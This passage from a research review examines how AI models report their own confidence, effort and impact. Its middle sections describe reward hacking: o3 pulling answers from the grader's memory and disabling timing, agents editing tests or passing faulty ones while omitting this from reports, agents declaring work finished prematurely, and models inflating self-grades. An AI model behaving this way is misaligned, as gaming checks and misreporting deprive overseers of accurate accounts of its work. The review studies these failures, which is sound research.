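In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract at no cost or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. It could see its earlier decisions and results. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could fulfill about half of them, which meant that accepting them all would earn nothing on average.

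GPT-4.1 remained about as confident as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become slightly less confident, and because it was risk-averse, this was enough to make it decline many more contracts. Its ability to recognize which tasks it could do had not improved. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50 percent after seeing itself fail about half the time.

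The models' decisions were mostly reasonable given the probabilities they reported. If a model believes it has an 80 percent chance of success, it expects to gain 60 cents from a contract and should normally accept. But if its real chance is 40 percent, it will lose 20 cents on average by accepting. The reported probabilities also predict what the models choose to do, which suggests that they are meaningful.

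### Confidence during longer tasks

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 multi-step software problems and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after each tool call. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, so at first their predictions got better at distinguishing these from tasks they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and by the later steps their predictions distinguished the two groups less well than at the start.

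Most of the OpenAI models became better at telling successes from failures as they worked. Models that reasoned before answering were no less overconfident than the others and no better at telling successes from failures.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model read the record of the work so far and estimated the chance of success. Another copy reviewed the finished work. The table shows the average estimates.

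| Stage of the work | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter done | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Half done | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters done | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, confidence fell during the work by similar amounts whether the attempt would succeed or fail, so the drop was of little use as a warning. The results may differ from Barkan and colleagues' partly because Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to look for signs of confusion.

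The table also shows that Claude Opus 4.5 overestimated its success by 31 percentage points early on, underestimated it by 10 points near the end, and overestimated it by 34 points once the work was finished. Correcting for the model's bias at one stage would therefore make its estimates worse at another.

Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by asking the reviewers to search for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct. Average estimates fell by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell equally for good and bad work, so the search added no information about which work was good, and a statistical correction based on known results would have worked better. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad work, but the sample was too small to establish this.

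GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were overconfident about other models' solutions as well as their own, so favoring their own work does not explain their overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions above other models', but Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT's solutions to its own.

### Confidence without self-reports

A model's reported confidence may be a poor guide to what it can detect about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoided self-reports by using games modeled on animal experiments. In one game, a model was first shown how well a teammate did on other questions. It could then answer each question itself or pass it to the teammate, to get as many right as possible. A model with some ability to detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

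Many of the models did this to some extent. Ackerman compared their choices with whether they had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, after accounting for visible signs of difficulty such as subject and length. The correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When Ackerman used the uncertainty in a model's answer probabilities instead of its correctness, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

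The models used this signal poorly. Some almost never passed on a question, even when the teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its teammate scored higher together than either would have alone, and only on two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

Another game tested whether a model could anticipate its own answer. Ackerman repeated a question from the earlier test without showing the model its previous answer, told it that answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. To succeed reliably, the model had to work out what it would normally say and avoid saying it. Some models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to answer again, but the increase was at most about half of what perfect self-prediction would allow. None of the simpler strategies Ackerman considered, such as guessing at random, explained the results of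 three OpenAI models on either of two sets of questions.

These games provide better evidence of self-monitoring than Blandfort and Pawar found in self-reports, but they test a narrower ability. A model that can detect its uncertainty about one chemistry question may still be unable to estimate how often it answers chemistry questions correctly. The games also show that information can affect a model's choices even when the model uses it poorly, so a poor report doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

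### From predicted success to optimization power

Overconfidence can greatly inflate the Op that a model computes from its predicted success rate. Suppose two of eight equally likely outcomes count as success, so the baseline success rate is 25 percent. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time has an Op of 0.27 nats, if its outcomes are spread evenly within the successes and within the failures. If it predicts 90 percent success, it will compute 0.95 nats, more than three times the true value.

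The small transformers described earlier tended to make the opposite error, possibly because they overestimated baseline success. A model could make both mistakes, and the table shows the result if it expected 90 percent success with its own choices and 70 percent without them.

| Forecasts | Success with the model | Success at baseline | Op (nats) | Imp (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 25% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
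| Too optimistic about its own success | 90% | 25% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Too optimistic about both | 90% | 70% | 0.51 | 0.12 |

A model that made both mistakes would overstate its optimization power (Op) and understate its impact (Imp). The experiments on success did not ask models what would have happened without them, so evidence of overconfidence is not enough to predict the direction of the error.

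The error can be larger when success is rare. Suppose the baseline is an earlier model that solves 5 percent of a set of software tasks. If we record only success or failure, a model that solves 22 percent has an impact of 0.17 nats. If it predicts 77 percent, as Gemini 3 Pro did on average in Kaddour and colleagues' test of finished work, it will compute 1.78 nats, about ten times the correct value.

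To estimate its optimization well, a model also has to predict which tasks it is likely to solve, not just how many. Suppose a model succeeds 95 percent of the time on half its tasks and 25 percent on the other half, and the baseline is 25 percent for all of them. Its Op is 1.13 nats on the easier tasks and zero on the harder ones, for an average of 0.57. If it predicts 60 percent for every task, its average prediction is right, but the Op calculated from its predictions is only 0.27 nats.

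Researchers could extend these tests by also asking the model to predict the baseline success rate. For a software task, a useful baseline is how often an earlier model or a human programmer would solve it in the same time. Leaving the code alone is a poor baseline because the bug would remain, so any success would count as an infinite impact. Researchers could then measure both success rates and compare them with the model's two predictions, which would show whether it misjudges its own ability, the baseline, or both.

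## What agents report about their effort and about chasing the score

Models' ratings of their own motivation agree only weakly with the effort visible in their answers, even though being able to look back at a finished task should make it easier for them to report how hard they tried and what they were trying to achieve. Soothing words can also shift a model's ratings of its own state when its situation hasn't changed. Models are better at recognizing when they have reward hacked, though they often leave it out of their reports. Neither motivation ratings nor answers about reward hacking show how strongly a model pursued its score.

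### Ratings of motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (*Motivation in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models rated tasks such as explaining code high and tasks such as counting to a billion low. When they rated every task twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average, so they were not arbitrary.

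Nahum and colleagues compared the ratings with behavior by having the models do the tasks and asking a language model to judge the answers. Some models also rated their motivation again after the tasks, with their answers in view.

| Feature of the answer | Correlation with the rating before the task | Correlation with the rating after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Effort, as judged by a language model | 0.31 | 0.44 |
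| Completeness, as judged by a language model | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Even at a correlation of 0.44, the ratings accounted for only about 19 percent of the variation in judged effort. The ratings given afterwards may have matched judged effort better because the models could read their own answers, and anyone can guess that a short, careless answer took little effort.

The earlier ratings could also correlate with effort without any self-knowledge. The type of task accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the ratings, and the tasks included physical actions and requests that a model might refuse on legal or ethical grounds. A model that rates such tasks low and then answers them briefly will appear to have self-knowledge. Comparing several attempts at the same task would remove this problem.

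Some of the ratings seem to come from what people write about motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the answers about people and 0.39 with those about AI. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which participants expected of people but not of AI.

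The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate conversation, so they contain some information about its preferences. They predicted effort less reliably. When Nahum and colleagues described a task as futile or meaningless, the models' ratings fell and their answers became shorter and worse. Encouragement and promises of money consistently raised the ratings, but their effects on effort and quality varied, so a model could report more motivation and work no harder.

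### Declaring the work finished

An agent that declares a task finished is implicitly claiming that it has done enough work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents had to keep building on their own code. They reported that a step was complete, without mentioning any failing check or missing requirement, in 52 percent of the steps they failed and 73 percent of the steps they passed. If half of all steps succeed, such a report raises the probability of success from 50 to only 58 percent.

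Lack of time explained few of these failures, since only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. The agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. Two Claude models reported gaps more often than the others, in 68 and 52 percent of their failed steps, but they also stopped with time left.

An experimenter can test whether an agent had really finished by making it continue. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions for a poem-writing model that would please a hidden judge. It had a budget for getting scores from the judge but often submitted its work early. When an automatic message told it to keep going, it usually replied that it had run out of useful ideas, though on average more than half the budget was left.

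Scores could still improve. They rose when a fresh copy replaced the agent at each submission and received its files and a summary of its work. Combining these handovers with general advice and an assurance that high scores were possible produced roughly twice the score of an ordinary run. However, an unspent budget doesn't show how much improvement remains. When the agent had to spend 95 percent of the budget before it could finish, it spent much of that retesting old instructions in large batches.

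In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play games. When a program's results had not reached a ceiling, the agent tended to stop once the session record reached a certain length, which depended on the model and hardly at all on the game. So an agent that says it has run out of ideas may only have reached the length at which it usually stops.

Agents may keep working after they declare a task complete. *CompressionBench* (2026) instructed agents to keep compressing a language model until the time limit. In 17 of 36 runs, they changed the model's weights again after first declaring the task complete.

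Agents can also continue too long. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gathered information with tools, and some knew their action limit. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 made these agents answer at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They sent about twice as many requests to a failing source but were no more successful. The time an agent spends on a task is therefore a poor measure of how much useful optimization it does.

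Reports may be more accurate when agents have a good way to check their results. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents estimated their own scores well on a predictive task but overestimated them on a generative one. The comparison is rough because the agents checked their work in different ways.

### A tool that promises relief

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether a description alone could change a model's report. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With each action, they had to rate their discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider uses these words only for the models' outputs and makes no claim about feelings.

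In some runs, the models could use a tool that supposedly cleared "processing strain" and returned the system to a neutral state. It only sent back a message that the reset was complete. In other runs, they had a neutral tool that checked whether the system was working. The table shows how the average rating changed immediately after a model used each tool, and how much the rating rose between the first ten actions and those after the fortieth.

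| Model | Change after relief tool | Change after neutral tool | Rise over session with relief tool | Rise over session with neutral tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.47 | 1.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | 1.26 | 2.78 |

The ratings fell after a call to the relief tool, although the task was still impossible. They fell about as much on average when Szeider kept the tool's soothing description but made the tool return a neutral message.

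The immediate falls in ratings may exaggerate the relief tool's effect. The tool's description invited models to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Szeider replies that models also chose when to use the neutral tool, but that tool's description contained no such invitation. Changes over whole sessions are better evidence because they depend less on when a model used the tool. By that measure, the relief tool made a clear difference for three models and a small one for Gemini. Triggering the tool at random times could remove the remaining doubt.

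Szeider also told the models to base their ratings only on the success of their submissions and to ignore the language about strain. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the tool. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

A useful measurement changes when the quantity it measures changes and otherwise stays the same. A bathroom scale that showed a lower weight whenever someone called it a slimming scale would be useless for tracking a diet, even if it gave the same reading twice in a row. The models' ratings have a similar fault. If a rating falls from 5 to 3, a developer can't tell whether the task became easier or the model was shown soothing text.

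Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill, which can reduce a patient's pain because the patient expects it to. The tool's description might similarly have changed something inside the model, which the model then reported correctly. Or nothing relevant may have changed, and the model wrote ratings that fitted the description. Either way, the ratings were not evidence of progress on the task.

Looking at a model's activations could help distinguish these explanations. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to find an internal signal for a task going badly. This signal rose in three open models as failures accumulated. If a soothing description lowered a model's rating but not this signal, the rating would probably be unfaithful. If it lowered both, the sugar-pill explanation would be more plausible.

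The signal also rose before models cheated on difficult or impossible coding tasks, and reducing it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less. Reducing it much further made the model interpret failing tests as passing. But in GPT-OSS-20B, the signal could not distinguish cheating from honest failure, so it is not a general measure of how strongly a model is chasing a score.

### Recognizing reward hacking

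A model may find it easier to recognize what it did than to rate its own state. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Instead, o3 found the correct answer in the grading program's memory, returned it, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time. METR asked ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently judged its reward hacking to be what the user wanted.

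An outside reader could probably have given the same answers. METR used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to look for cheating in records of o3's work, although it raised many false alarms that people had to check. Asking o3 about its plan tests whether it understands the task and what the user wants, rather than whether it has privileged access.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents raise the problem without being asked. The agents built models to predict outcomes from deliberately flawed data. In one task, the same sources appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up a source's typical result instead of predicting the outcome from the other information. This worked on the public test but not on hidden data with new sources. Judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking.

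Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88 percent of the runs in which they clearly exploited it, but agents that mentioned a shortcut did not always recognize it as illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its reward-hacking runs and explicitly questioned its validity in 1.1 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2 and 34.7 percent. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment barely changed the rate of reward hacking, which was 56.3 percent with the request and 55.6 percent without it.

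*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compared what agents wrote in their reasoning with what they told the user. Each coding task had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a program had to ignore punctuation when it checked for palindromes, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty test.

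Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and nearly always reported the contradiction. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts. They recognized the contradiction in their reasoning in 97 percent of these cases, but explained it clearly in their reports in only 30 percent.

| Model | Attempts with cheating, out of 120 | Cheating attempts with a clear explanation | Cheating attempts in which the model recognized the contradiction but did not disclose it |
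|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |

Most of the remaining reports disclosed only part of the problem, for instance by mentioning a "compatibility value" without admitting that it broke the specification. A report that all tests passed was also literally true. So a missing admission is poor evidence that a model did not recognize what it was doing. Statements made in advance were no better as evidence, since GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas.

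Ozer and Nti describe the comparison of reasoning and reports as exploratory. Two language models classified the reasoning and reports, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models studied. The instructions were also somewhat ambiguous, because agents were asked to follow the specification but a task was accepted only if every test passed. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that agents could leave the faulty test failing, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

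### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make models disclose more. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, another message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty. That reward doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

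In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put those numbers after its sentences, but the lengths didn't match. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't show what share of the misbehavior went unconfessed. The model would have concealed or overlooked about 9 percent of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44 percent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

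OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model's answers increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes, but its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it confessed in nearly all the cases where it had not complied. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent false account. The experiments were small, and a more capable model might find invention easier.

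Most of the missed cases came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Confession training can therefore help a model disclose the reward hacking it recognizes, but developers would still need other ways to find the rest.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025), which used a similar method, suggests that training a model to admit mistakes can also make it more likely to disclose other things. After being trained to admit factual errors, GPT-4.1 tended to reveal a hidden objective when questioned, even under pressure to conceal it. The experimenters had assigned that objective as part of the task. A model might find it harder to reveal an objective it had acquired in training, because it would have no instructions to repeat.

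### When the self-report determines the reward

Confession training rewards accurate reports. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) examines what happens when the report sets the reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. A model that grades its own work can do this by giving every answer the highest grade.

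Their proof makes three assumptions. Rewards range from 0 to 1, manipulation always earns 1 and is always available, and honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. If each future reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, a model that always manipulates receives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1−γ). A model that works honestly for one round and then does as well as possible receives at most r + γ/(1−γ). The difference is at least:

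1/(1−γ) − (r + γ/(1−γ)) = 1 − r

If honest work earns at most 0.7, for example, the model loses at least 0.3 in reward by working honestly for a single round, whatever weight it gives to future reward. The proof shows which behavior earns the most reward, but training may not find it.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to summarize news articles, do simple arithmetic and classify film reviews. In one version, the model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward depended only on an external score. Grade inflation is the model's average grade for its own answers minus its average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

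For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and close to zero or negative when it did not. Inflation was therefore higher when the grade set the reward, but grades for summaries were still inflated when it did not.

The figure of 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. Africa and Ting measured a summary's accuracy by its overlap with a reference text, so a good summary worded differently could score low. The difference of 0.37 between the two versions is better evidence about incentives, because both used the same scoring. Some of that difference may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades. Llama's accuracy was about 0.05 when its own grade was the reward, compared with about 0.20 when it trained on external scores without grading itself.

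Unlike OpenAI's method for confessions, neither version rewarded the model for grading itself accurately. If an impact penalty relied on the model's own estimates, ignoring those estimates in training would also remove the incentive to report low numbers, but it wouldn't teach the model to estimate its impact well.

### How strongly a model pursued the score

An accurate admission of reward hacking tells us what a model did, but not how much it changed the result. Suppose two agents make identical admissions that they tampered with a test. Tampering raised one agent's chance of passing from 50 to 60 percent and the other's from 1 to 99 percent. If passing and failing are the only outcomes, their impacts are 0.02 and 4.50 nats.

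The strength of a model's pursuit could also mean how much discouragement it takes to stop it. Half of Ozer and Nti's original attempts included a note telling the agent that a human auditor would review every change to its files. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the note and 26 of 60 with it. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time, with or without the note, but stopped when the instructions gave priority to the specification.

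Kimi's reports were usually candid about what it had done, but an admission doesn't show how the model would have behaved under different instructions. After an agent cheats, an experimenter could ask how often it would have cheated if the task had included an auditor's note or a clearer specification. The experimenter could then run the task under those conditions to check the agent's answers.

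## Model estimates of their effect on work and on people

One everyday measure of a model's impact is time saved, which is the time a task would have taken without the model minus the time it took with it. In 2025, Anthropic used its model Claude to estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations, and the average estimate was about 80 percent. Anthropic had no measured savings to compare these estimates with. Claude's estimates of task length are somewhat informative, but they tend to be too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. Users' own estimates aren't a reliable substitute, because developers in a controlled trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

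Nobody observes how long a task would have taken without the model. Suppose someone writes a memo in 10 minutes with a chatbot's help. If the memo would otherwise have taken 50 minutes, the chatbot saved 80 percent of the time and made the writer 5 times as fast. If it would have taken 20 minutes, the chatbot saved 50 percent and made the writer twice as fast. When the percentage saved is high, a small difference in it can mean a large difference in speed. A writer who saves 90 percent of the time instead of 80 percent works 10 times as fast instead of 5.

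Time saved is a narrower measure than Imp, the KL divergence of what happens from what would have happened otherwise. Measuring time saved assumes the person would have done the same task to the same standard without the chatbot. A chatbot that saved no time but reversed a memo's recommendation could have a large impact that this measure misses.

### Claude's estimates of the time it saves

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) gave Claude transcripts of conversations from Anthropic's chat service. In one prompt, they asked how many hours a competent professional with the necessary knowledge, background and tools would need to do the assistant's work. In another, they asked how many minutes the user had spent, including time reading replies, thinking of questions and checking results.

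The tasks would have taken an average of 1.4 hours without AI, by Claude's estimates. The estimated time savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports. Some estimates were extreme, such as years for a programming task, so Tamkin and McCrory took the median for each type of task before averaging.

Randomized trials have typically found smaller savings. Tamkin and McCrory list results of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and some trials in which people lost time. They suggest that the trials may have used earlier models, or that Claude's estimates leave out work done after the conversation. For example, Claude estimated that users took 11 minutes to develop curriculum material that would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours, a speed-up of about 25 times. If a teacher then spent an hour correcting the material, the speed-up would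 be 3.8 times. Tamkin and McCrory prompted Claude to include directly relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude had to guess how much there was.

The savings also depend on whether the model's work succeeded. In a later report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge its own success from transcripts. The judged success rate was lower on tasks that would take a human longer. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 with a model, and the person has to redo every failure by hand. If the model succeeds 70 percent of the time, the task takes an average of 12 + 0.3 × 60 = 30 minutes, a speed-up of 2. A model that puts its success rate at 90 percent would calculate 18 minutes and a speed-up of 3.3. Overconfidence about success therefore inflates estimates of time saved, even when the model estimates both durations correctly.

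Tamkin and McCrory also extrapolated the savings to the US economy. They calculate that if everyone adopted existing AI over ten years, annual labor productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points, an increase as large as the growth rate since 2019. They describe this as an exercise rather than a prediction. The calculation takes Claude's time estimates as given and also relies on Claude to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their week.

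### Checking the estimates against tracked work

Tamkin and McCrory first tested whether Claude's time estimates stayed consistent when they reworded the prompt, for example by changing "skilled professional" to "employee with appropriate skills". Across 1,800 conversations, the logarithms of the estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. On a log scale, a difference between 10 and 20 minutes counts as much as one between 10 and 20 hours. Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, since a model that always doubled the true time would be perfectly consistent.

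A harder test used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had estimated how long each task would take and then tracked the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken.

| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
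| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tasks with their true times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory conclude that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers'. This fairly describes the rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the tasks. The difference is larger on the logarithmic scale, where the developers' estimates account for about 45 percent of the variation in tracked time and Claude's for about 21 percent.

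The test covers only estimates of how long software tasks take without AI. In the main study, Claude had more information because it could read whole conversations, but those conversations ranged from legal work to planning menus. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they have no real-world data to validate Claude's estimates from that study.

Success on this test wouldn't require self-knowledge, since another model could judge equally well how long a professional needs to fix a bug.

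### How compressed estimates distort the speed-up

Claude's time estimates varied much less than the developers'. It gave comparatively long times for short tasks and short times for long ones. This can reverse which tasks appear to benefit more from AI, as the table shows for two invented tasks.

| | Long task | Short task | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True time without the model | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 250 minutes |
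| Estimated time without the model | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Time with the model | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |
| True speed-up | 4 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Estimated speed-up | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |

The model made the long task four times as fast and did not speed up the short one, but the estimates show a larger speed-up for the short task. The average speed-up is 2.5 with either the true times or the estimates, so an average can be correct even when the estimate for every task is wrong. The estimated total time saved is also wrong, at 80 minutes instead of 180.

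If compression were the only error, a developer could correct for it. Both estimates in the table approximately fit this formula, with times in minutes:

estimated time ≈ 11 × (true time)^0.44

An estimator that followed this curve would be right about tasks of roughly 70 minutes, but would overestimate shorter tasks and underestimate longer ones. Someone with a set of tracked tasks could fit such a curve and reverse it to correct the estimates. But this correction also magnifies random errors. An estimate twice as high as the curve predicts becomes almost five times too high. A curve fitted to software tasks might also be wrong for teaching or law.

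Any estimator with little information should compress its estimates somewhat. If a task's title doesn't indicate its length, the best guess is close to the length of a typical task, which is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Claude's estimates might therefore be less compressed when it can read a whole conversation. Showing Claude ten tasks with their true times added little information about the next task and barely changed the correlation.

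Claude also tended to overestimate task times overall. Tamkin and McCrory infer that actual task times may be slightly shorter than the ones they report, and may vary more from task to task.

### Measuring one of the two times

Experimenters can measure how long work takes with the model instead of estimating it, because software can record when people are working. In a February 2026 note, METR did this with 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was supervising several agents.

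OpenAI's GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its instructions were to count only successful work and to ignore abandoned requests, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. Dividing the estimated time by the recorded time gave speed-ups of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. The logarithms of the two sets correlated at 0.83, and the judge was typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimate, with some larger misses. A threefold error in either direction could make a true speed-up of 4 appear as anything from 1.3 to 12. METR considers the method good enough to distinguish speed-ups of 1, 10 and 100.

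The correlation of 0.83 for METR's judge is higher than the developers' 0.67 in Tamkin and McCrory's test, but it measures agreement with other people's guesses, whereas the developers' figure measures agreement with tracked time. A judge that shared the guessers' mistakes would therefore score well. In 26 of the 34 cases, the person guessing had also done the work with AI.

The judge's time estimates were longer than the people's in most of the 34 cases. METR suggests several reasons. The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it could count work that the user undid in a later session. Staff also specialize in the tasks they do, so they would have finished sooner than a typical engineer. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, every answer was below the judge's figure.

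Models rate their own work too favorably in some self-reports, but that bias can't fully explain this error, because GPT-5 was judging work done with Anthropic's agent. Using a judge from another company would therefore not be enough to remove the error.

### Work that would not have existed

Even correct estimates of how long work takes with and without AI could overstate the model's effect, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which such tasks made up 27 percent of Claude-assisted work. In a sample of eight pieces of work from one METR employee, they made up about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI.

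Suppose a person uses AI to finish in 2 hours a day's work that would have taken 10 hours without it. If she would have skipped 4.7 hours of that work without AI, she would have spent only 5.3 hours working, so the model saved her 3.3 hours rather than 8. It also produced some extra work, which may be worth much less than the 4.7 hours it would have taken her.

Transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a speed-up of 4 and four hours in meetings with no speed-up. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speed-up is 2.5. METR regards its figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became.

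The method can capture the benefit of running several agents at once, which some trials miss. The employee with the highest speed-up ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while METR's 2025 trial had developers work on one task at a time. But the extra tasks may have been less valuable, and with a sample of seven people, METR can't establish that running agents in parallel caused the higher speed-up.

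### How well people judge their own speed-up

People know more than a model about their work and how they would do it unaided, but they also misjudge the baseline. METR (2026) notes in a later survey that developers in its early 2025 trial overestimated AI's time savings by an average of 40 percentage points. A developer would be wrong by this amount if she believed AI had cut her time by 20 percent when it had added 20 percent.

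METR knows of no other study that collected both estimates and experimental results for the same quantity from the same people. Its trial had only 16 developers. A second METR trial covered late 2025. METR cautions that the tasks in both trials may fall between those developers would choose without AI and those they would choose with it, which makes the results harder to interpret. Further trials are becoming more expensive because developers give up more when they work without AI.

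In the survey, 349 technical workers estimated changes in both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. This gap is consistent with people using some of the extra speed on less important tasks. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that these employees lowered their answers because they knew about the earlier trial.

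The survey had no measured speed-ups to compare with the answers. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public results for only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Staff at Anthropic have reported even larger effects. Employees using its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to a METR investigation published in November 2026 and described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because they answered informal polls with little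 effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

The difference between 12 and 1.9 doesn't measure the employees' error. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of it but doesn't speed up the other half. The project then takes about 54 hours, so it runs only 1.8 times as fast. The baselines also differ, since the employees compared their work with having no AI, while the benchmark comparison was with an earlier period when Anthropic already had AI.

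These results make human answers a poor standard for judging a model's estimates. If METR's staff overestimated their daily speed-ups as the developers in the trial did, GPT-5's higher estimates were even further from the true speed-ups than from the staff's estimates. To validate a model's estimates, researchers need to randomly assign people's tasks to be done with or without the model.

### Rating how much of the research Claude leads

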